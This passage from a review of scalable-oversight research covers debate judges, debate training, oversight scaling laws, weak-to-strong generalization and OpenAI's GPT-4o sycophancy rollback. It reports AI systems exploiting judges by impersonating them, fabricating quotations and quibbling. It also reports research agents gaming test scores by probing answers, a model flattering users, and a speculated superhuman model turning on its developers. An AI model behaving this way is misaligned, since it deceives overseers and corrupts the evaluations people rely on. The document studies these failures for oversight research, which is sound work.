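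Model judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain than people did. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about the topics, debate helped some models significantly and others hardly at all.

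Panels of judges were not a reliable remedy. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three. In panels of three copies, a judge who alone held the right view gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view switched to the right one only 18% of the time. When panels mixed different models, lone judges switched more often when they were wrong than when they were right, and this difference was clear in panels of seven. These results fit Voudouris, Witte and Akata's prediction that larger panels don't help when their members share a bias.

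### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate improves a model judge's verdicts in a setting where nothing was hidden from the judge. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, a copy of the same model, then decided whether to agree, and the two exchanged arguments. A weaker judge saw the problem and the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

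They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores on right and wrong solutions. If a proposer is right 61% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution would have 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because it would never catch a wrong one. The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in percentage points.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy |
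| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 |

In the three pairings that improved, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The larger Qwen pairing's gain in macro-F1 halved to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the size of the gains depends on details of the set-up.

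Two conditions separated the pairings that improved from those that didn't. First, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution; being better at solving the problem wasn't enough. Second, the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In a review of transcripts, the smaller gpt-oss model worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. These conditions come from only five pairings, and neither condition held in the two that didn't improve, so the study can't show which one matters more.

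Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who saw only the solution and that statement did as well as judges who saw the whole exchange. The procedure that worked was much like that of Saunders and colleagues, who had given labelers model-written critiques.

A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, casts doubt on the second condition. It added mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics tend to make mistakes on harder problems. But the researchers concluded that their judges were probably mostly accepting the critic's claims without checking them, even though this pairing was one of the three in which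 judges had seemed to check claims for themselves.

If a judge mostly defers to the critic, its verdicts can be only about as good as the critic's, and they depend on the critic being honest. The critics in these experiments could agree with a correct solution and were not trained to win. A commenter on the post objected that this was a grader with extra steps, not an adversarial debate. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favored debate because it penalizes judges who usually agree with the proposer. The researchers replied with the accuracy figures in the table, where the gains are real but mostly smaller than in macro-F1.

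Debate's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with. On the mathematics problems, debate raised the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 from 0.68 with consultancy to 0.75, but a judge who saw only the solution also scored 0.75. On these problems, debate only undid the harm from letting the proposer argue its case. On the three code and logic pairings that improved, debate also beat the solution-only judge by a wide margin.

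### Training models with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have only asked existing models to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with a model's judgments in place of people's. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and left the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unchanged.

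The same policy played two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob wrote a critique, and a judge decided whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remainder, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The comparison condition left out Bob. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third condition, which rewarded Alice for correct answers and served as an upper bound.

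Without Bob, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Alice began to insert comments impersonating the judge or an imaginary Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the policy didn't exploit the judge this way late in training, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

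Peak accuracy was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers. The performance gap recovered is therefore

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45$$

Here "weak" performance means the performance of the policy trained without a critic, not the judge's own. The 45% is uncertain because the gain is only two percentage points and the ceiling comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important. A company without an answer key couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, so it wouldn't know when to stop training.

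The stability depended on limiting Bob to short critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think models trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A company would notice a critic that always wins, but without an answer key it might miss subtler exploitation.

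Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, but late in training he rarely conceded and quibbled over ambiguous wording in the problems, just as he did when the prompt told him to argue against Alice. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and she learned to solve the problems.

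To test a weaker judge, they stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited the verdict to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply helped, and training with the weakened judge then produced a policy nearly as accurate as the one from the normal judge with one critique. Elasky and colleagues had found no value in further replies, but their debaters weren't training against the judge.

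Two other findings show how hard it is to keep a judge reliable under training. In a preliminary test, Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, as labelers did with summaries in 2020. The policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. They also trained Bob, the critic, with access to the correct answers. He quickly became good at recognizing wrong solutions, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth.

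A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues had less favorable results. Debate made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems Wells's team used and the limits it put on its model's reasoning. Until more groups have trained models this way, it's unclear how much the DeepMind result depends on careful tuning.

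### As the capability gap widens

The DeepMind judge was only somewhat weaker than the policy. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. In the standard formula, a player rated $E_1$ beats one rated $E_2$ with probability

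$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A player 400 Elo points behind wins about 9% of the time. But a model's skill at an oversight game doesn't always rise with its general ability. Engels and colleagues modeled this skill as flat while a model is too weak to play, then rising, then flat again once extra ability no longer helps. If the overseer's skill has leveled off near the top, a much more capable opponent may be only slightly better at the game.

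They fitted this model to four games. When the system under oversight was 400 points above its overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about hidden identities), 10.0% for detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates were lower for even stronger systems.

These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but they require more steps, each of which can fail. Debate did best of the four games, but oversight still failed almost half of the time. The estimates extrapolate from games between language models, so they are better evidence of how quickly a method could fail than of the actual odds with a superhuman system.

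### From checkable answers to open-ended work

Researchers use mathematics, code and stories because they can check the judge's answers against an answer key. They can also use these tasks to rule out methods. If a critic can fool a judge about arithmetic, there is little reason to trust the same procedure with a policy report.

Success on these tasks is harder to generalize. A mathematical solution either has the right final answer or doesn't, and finding one bad step can be enough to decide which. The judge can also sometimes solve the problem without help, as Flash Lite did for about 67% of the DeepMind problems. But the tasks were harder in one respect. Because the verdict depended only on the final answer, a judge who spotted a bad step still had to work out whether the answer was right anyway.

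Kenton and colleagues name summarizing long or complex material as one of the tasks where debate would be most useful. Suppose Bob objects that a summary of battery research leaves out an experiment. He may be right, but every summary leaves out most experiments, so the judge has to know whether this one matters. Alice can say it doesn't, and neither of them can settle the question with a calculation. In mathematics, Bob's quibbles about wording rarely won a majority of votes, but a judge who doesn't know the field may be unable to tell a quibble from a serious omission.

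Training also needs a way to choose between two flawed answers, a problem Michael describes as underexplored. For example, one summary might leave out an important experiment while another exaggerates a finding. The experiments with two fixed answers avoid this problem because one answer is always right.

Some open-ended tasks also have no single correct answer for a debate to reveal. In a report on climate policy, the arguments that matter depend on how the reader weighs costs today against harm later. Michael argues that debaters would need to know how the person they serve weighs such tradeoffs, and that people may be wrong about what they want. Elasky and colleagues hope debate can break a vague judgment into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they haven't yet tested this on open-ended work.

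## Training strong models on weak supervision

Critiques and debate are meant to make the evaluator's judgments more accurate. Another approach is to train a strong model on flawed judgments and see whether it learns the intended task anyway. Suppose people answer a thousand questions about battery chemistry and get a quarter of them wrong. A model trained on their answers might learn to imitate them, including their mistakes. But if it already knows a lot of chemistry from pretraining, it might need the answers only to learn what kind of task this is. It could then correctly answer many of the questions that the people got wrong.

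Burns and colleagues at OpenAI called the second outcome weak-to-strong generalization. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to bring out what the model has already learned.

This work bears mainly on the third question, whether methods keep working as systems become more capable than their evaluators, because researchers can make the gap between supervisor and model as wide as they like. It also extends the first question, about human judgment as a training signal, to judgments that are often wrong. It doesn't address the second question, because it doesn't make the evaluators better at judging.

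### How the experiment works

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. For each task, they followed the same steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to half of the training questions. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labeled the other half. On yes-or-no questions its labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of yes.
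3. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and the copy trained on correct answers the student had recovered.

There were three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 standard question sets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, all converted to yes-or-no form. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modeling, it had to predict which of two chatbot answers a labeler had preferred. The table gives the results of simply training on the weak labels.

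| Task | Gap recovered | As the gap between models widens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises or holds steady |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, which was surprising for such simple training. But on chess puzzles, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training, so training on weak labels can also hide ability that a model already has.

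### Why reward modeling is the important case

Reward modeling is the closest of the three to the 2020 summarization work, and the students recovered the least of the gap between supervisor and strong model there. In an invented example, if the supervisor predicted 65% of labelers' choices and the strong model could have predicted 75%, the student would predict about 66%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. One of them, Jeff Wu, had worked on both the summarization paper and the book project.

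They left open why the language tasks went so much better. One possibility is that pretraining gives a model a clear representation of what makes a statement about science true, but a much vaguer one of what OpenAI's labelers liked in a chatbot's answer.

The "correct" answers in this experiment were the labelers' own choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict the labelers' approval, including their mistakes. The experiment tests whether a student can avoid repeating the errors of a small model, but not those of the labelers.

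Recovery improved when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, ignoring which answers labelers had preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. Stopping the later training at the best moment brought recovery to between 30% and 40%, but the researchers needed the answer key to find that moment.

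They also didn't train a policy against their reward model, the stage where overoptimization had appeared in the summarization work. Jan Leike, another member of the team, acknowledged this gap in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). Many of his proposals for using the method depended on a strong reward model trained this way, and the team hadn't yet studied how well one would withstand optimization.

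### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training penalizes the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label, even if the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to correct this with an auxiliary confidence loss, which gives the student some credit for sticking to its own view:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

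Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 (yes) if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 (no) otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

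The two penalties together are equivalent to training the student toward a mixture of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% chance of yes and the student gives 90%, which rounds to 1. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is

$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$$

Without the extra term, training would pull the student down toward 0.3. With it, the student can go on saying yes.

For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. However, the term sometimes made results slightly worse when the two models were closer in size.

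The formula treats a confident student the same way whether the student is right or wrong. If the supervisor correctly gives 70% and the student wrongly gives 10%, the target is 17.5%, and the student keeps its mistake. The method therefore relies on the student already being right more often than its supervisor when they disagree. The researchers also set the threshold so that half of each batch of answers counted as yes, which made sense because they had balanced their questions. They considered such balancing feasible only for tasks with few possible answers, which rules out training a model to write summaries.

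The benefit of the confidence loss is also less certain with smaller models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The larger model beat its supervisor on all 21 sets of questions where there was room for improvement. Adding the confidence loss improved the result on 16 of the 21, but the gains were small and uneven enough that they could have been due to chance. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at about that size.

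### Imitating the supervisor's errors

The main objection is that training rewards the student for predicting the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a sufficiently capable student would copy its supervisor perfectly and perform no better. Burns and colleagues began to see this when the student was much stronger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

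They also found that larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but warned that this might not hold when people supervise a superhuman model. Their students had not learned to predict small language models, whereas a future model trained on enormous amounts of human writing might be very good at predicting what a person would say.

To test an extreme case, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question and asking the student what it thought. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, although the loss still helped on several tasks. This is the most worrying result in the paper because the students knew just as much as before and the supervisors were just as accurate. The only change was that the students could easily tell what the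 supervisor would say.

Human errors may also be more systematic than a small model's. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples. Students could often ignore random errors, but they quickly learned the pattern when the labels were wrong on the longest questions. A labeler who favors long answers would give a student a similarly simple pattern to learn.

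People's mistakes also tend to cluster on hard questions. The researchers approximated this by training models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The training improved the models on average, but on the hardest puzzles it didn't help and sometimes made them slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. The researchers didn't claim to have answered the objection about human errors. They suggested checking it by having people, perhaps even third graders, supervise strong models.

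### Answers the student may have seen before

Another objection is that the students' pretraining data probably included human answers to similar questions, which would make their ability unusually easy to draw out. With only five examples in the prompt, the largest models could do many of the language tasks about as well as they could after full training on correct answers.

Burns and colleagues replied with an experiment on images. Before the experiment, the student models had learned only from unlabeled images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. Another student recovered 58%.

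This shows that the effect doesn't require a student that has seen human answers. It is weaker evidence about superhuman knowledge, because people had defined the categories and could check them by looking. The researchers presented it as a proof of concept and still listed pretraining as a reason their results might be too optimistic.

### When a student should surpass its supervisor

Theorists have since tried to explain when a student can do better than its labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends an earlier result that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree:

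$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

In the simplest version of the bound, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between them, all measured as average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The key assumption is that the student can learn the truth but can't learn some of the supervisor's mistakes. A student that fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can will then differ from them mostly where they are wrong. If the student can reproduce every mistake, the disagreement can fall to zero, and the bound then guarantees no improvement. This is consistent with what happened when OpenAI made the supervisor trivial to imitate.

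This can work even when the student is no more powerful than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a simple setting where the two are equally powerful and only a shortage of labeled examples keeps the student from copying the teacher exactly. Stopping training early can also prevent exact copying. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes a student that learns the main pattern in the labels before it learns the teacher's mistakes.

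More weak labels therefore won't necessarily help. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student with a good enough start from pretraining improves at first, then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in its own framework, where training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer however much data there is. Both results are about simplified models, but the limit they describe comes from the kind of error that labelers' shared misconceptions would cause.

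### Better labels from debate and filtering

If the supervisor's bias sets the limit, improving the supervisor should raise that limit. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debate to improve the supervisor. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argued over whether an answer was correct, in three turns. The researchers added the transcript to the question and trained a 7-billion-parameter supervisor on the combined text with correct labels. They did this four times with different debates, averaged the four supervisors' predictions, and trained the larger model on the averages.

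| Task | Supervisor alone | Student, ordinary labels | Student, labels from debates | Student, correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Everyday reasoning | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Preferred chatbot answers | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

On science questions, the share of the gap recovered rose from 44% to 76%, a gain of only 1.1 percentage points in accuracy. Most of that came from averaging over several debates, since a supervisor trained with a single debate recovered only 50%. On preferred answers, the task closest to RLHF, the share recovered doubled to 70%. But all of the accuracies were close to chance, even with correct labels, so the 70% is a gain of 1.4 points between models that had learned almost nothing. The two models were also close in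 size. The study usefully demonstrates that the approaches can be combined, but it provides little evidence about how they would work across a large gap.

Other methods try to avoid the worst labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier to recognize questions that the strong model can answer by itself, and uses the model's own answers for those questions. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which of its labels are right, then makes each student the teacher of a larger one. OpenAI had earlier tried a similar chain of models without filtering the labels. It helped on chess, where small steps in model size worked much better than one large step, but not on reward modeling.

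Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) worry that a weak supervisor may be unable to give reliable labels or final verdicts on complex work, so in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* they train the stronger model on the weak model's critiques instead.

### Methods found by AI agents

Every method for weak-to-strong training can be scored, so the problem suits automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem at Anthropic. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student model had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better.

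Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost Anthropic put at about $18,000. OpenAI's student models had recovered about a tenth of the gap on this kind of task, so if the agents' result held up for larger models, it would remove much of the reason for the original paper's pessimism about reward modeling.

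So far, the agents' methods have not worked consistently across tasks and models. Their best method beat the human-tuned methods on both mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and preference data. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

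The way that method works helps to explain the failure. It combines the strong model's own opinion with the weak label, weighted by an estimate of how reliable the label is. Suppose the strong model gives a 70% chance that answer A is better, and the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time in such cases, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

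so the method overrules the label and trains the student toward A. If the strong model had no opinion and gave each answer 50%, the label would stand. On the production data, Sonnet's opinions were too faint to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for those opinions badly, by making the model choose A or B without reasoning first, and they haven't ruled out that a better way of asking would work.

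The agents also had help that no one supervising a superhuman system would have. They could submit predictions on the test questions as often as they liked and see the gap recovered each time. Some changed their prediction on a single question and learned the correct answer by checking whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. On the coding task, agents ignored the supervisor and ran the programs to see which worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

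Without an answer key, a company wouldn't know whether its student had learned the task or the supervisor's mistakes. Leike called relying on the method in that situation a "leap of faith on generalization" and said he was not a fan of it. A superhuman model would probably recognize when its developers were taking that leap, which would be a natural moment to turn on them. He preferred to combine weak-to-strong training with other methods, for example by training the strongest model on judgments people had made with AI assistance, or by checking one model's claims against those of a copy trained differently. EleutherAI likewise concluded that someone still has to verify the result with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

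### What happens with human supervisors

Almost all of these results come from models supervising other models. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, also used people. They had online workers write 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, with one or two minutes for each, then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on those answers. One worker explained a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an uncharted forest in nature. A trained model gave the correct meaning, and another worker chose its answer over the original.

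For more than 20% of the instructions, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one. They therefore judged some of the model's answers to be better than the hasty ones it learned from, though they tended to be more confident when they chose the human answer.

The researchers also compared two ways of using people's choices between answers. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of RLHF without a separate reward model. The other, which they call iterative label refinement, uses the choices to improve the training data instead. Two models each train on a different half of the written answers and write new answers for the other half. An evaluator chooses between the old and new answers, the researchers replace some of the originals that lose, and a fresh model trains on the improved set.

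When small models stood in for people, DPO improved the student little or not at all, and refinement worked better. Because the small models' choices were unreliable, DPO needed a strong KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, but that penalty also kept the student too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors in its first training data. The unreliable choices still helped refinement, since replacing answers without using an evaluator made the results worse.

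With human workers, DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then leveled off, while refinement kept improving over the two rounds the researchers ran. GPT-4o judged the final answers. The human results looked most like the simulations with poor written answers but reliable choices between answers. Workers in a hurry wrote bad explanations but could still recognize good ones, so the study tested flawed human writing much more than flawed human judgment. The researchers note that a time limit may not produce the same errors as a real lack of ability. They also didn't test RLHF with a separate reward model, the form OpenAI used for summaries.

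Flawed human judgment may sometimes be worse than none. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model trained on labels it had generated itself was substantially better at judging how helpful and harmless answers were than one trained on crowdsourced human preferences. On mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, the method did as well as training on correct labels. This suggests that strong models have already learned a good deal about what people want from an answer. Without outside labels, though, nothing corrects a model's own errors. EleutherAI similarly argued that repeatedly retraining a student on its own labels might lead it to whatever concept comes most naturally to it, even one unrelated to the task.

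The experiments on wide gaps in ability, the confidence loss, the supervisors trained with debates and the agents' discoveries all still use small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. A closer test would train a strong model on labels from people who had as much time as they wanted but didn't understand the field. Experts would then score the model separately on the questions where most of the labelers made the same mistake.

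## Evidence from deployed systems and current practice

In 2022, OpenAI applied its summarization method to ordinary customer requests, and companies have trained assistants on human feedback ever since. These products are strong evidence on the first question, whether human judgment works as a training signal. They are weaker evidence on the other two, because a company usually knows whether people liked an answer but seldom whether it was right. Mathematics is the main exception, since a computer can check some of the answers.

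### What InstructGPT's labelers judged

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 that they called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request. Ranking made labeling much faster, because one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The requests ranged from brainstorming to rewriting, and only about 4% of those used for the reward model asked for summaries. The contractors hadn't written most of the requests, so they had to infer what each user wanted.

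The method worked well. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

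OpenAI generally told labelers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible, since their guesses would have added noise, but it also removed most of the cases that could have tested oversight. Customers could still ask InstructGPT about the skipped subjects, and its answers then depended on how well it generalized from the subjects labelers had judged. Ouyang and colleagues saw some encouraging signs of generalization, since InstructGPT could follow instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were rare in its training. However, they gave only examples of this, not measurements, and a model can follow an instruction and still give a wrong answer.

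Approval and correctness sometimes diverged even on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode, and suspected that the model hedged because they had told labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time and that most comparisons had only one labeler. They acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of those labelers and of the researchers who instructed them, not those of people in general. They also acknowledged that their work didn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but they regarded RLHF as a building block for methods that would.

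### Users' approval as a reward

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI could train on their reactions. That month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

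In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as one of the signals it normally used. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it disclosed that the update had added a new reward signal based on those ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

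A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or scores, so these numbers are invented. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. With $w = 0.2$, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With $w = 0.4$, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when $w$ passes one third, although neither signal has changed its score for either answer.

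OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but its automatic evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update.

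The A/B test measured only approval and use, so it could show that people liked the update more than the old model, but not that it served them better. OpenAI's accounts include no comparison of models that each left out one of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings and how much from the other changes.

These ratings also differ from the judgments OpenAI used for summaries and InstructGPT. Trained labelers compared several answers under instructions, whereas a ChatGPT user usually sees one answer, chooses whether to rate it, and applies any standard they like. Users know better than labelers what they meant to ask, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone who asks about their own business plan or their quarrel with a sister has a personal stake in the answer, and experiments have found that people rate sycophantic advice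 more highly. The episode is therefore good evidence against relying on users' ratings, but weaker evidence about trained labelers' comparisons.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' judgment and to let some users try updates early. These remedies are reasonable for a flaw that people can recognize, and OpenAI took about two days to conclude that the update was misbehaving. If the update had instead made subtle errors about chemistry more convincing, users might have given it the same good ratings, and the expert testers might not have noticed anything odd.

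### Where training signals come from now

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes InstructGPT's procedure as the standard one. It lists AI feedback and verifiable rewards among the procedure's extensions. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example by running code on a set of tests or by comparing a final answer in mathematics with an answer key.

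OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it updated ChatGPT by first training a model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), and whether users liked them. It didn't specify which of these judgments came from people.

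OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, gives a little more detail about what the company rewards. OpenAI taught the model to apply the Model Spec by having it work through many examples, and penalized cheating and unauthorized actions. OpenAI also changed how it graded answers during reinforcement learning. But the card's description of this training doesn't list the sources of reward or how much each one counted, so an outsider can't work out how much Astra still depends on human preferences. The description doesn't mention critiques or debate either, though it is short enough that OpenAI could have used them and left them out.

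Some current practices resemble critiques. For its submission to a mathematics challenge called First Proof, OpenAI had the model that wrote the proofs exchange messages with ChatGPT, partly to verify them. People chose the best attempts at some of the problems. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist malicious instructions by pitting it against another model that searched for instructions that would work. This is adversarial, like debate, but the attacker tries to expose a weakness in the model's behavior, and nobody has to decide which of two arguments is right. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that researchers had discussed scalable oversight mostly in theoretical terms. DeepMind's experiment in training a Gemini model with debate is more direct evidence, but it was a research project, not product training.

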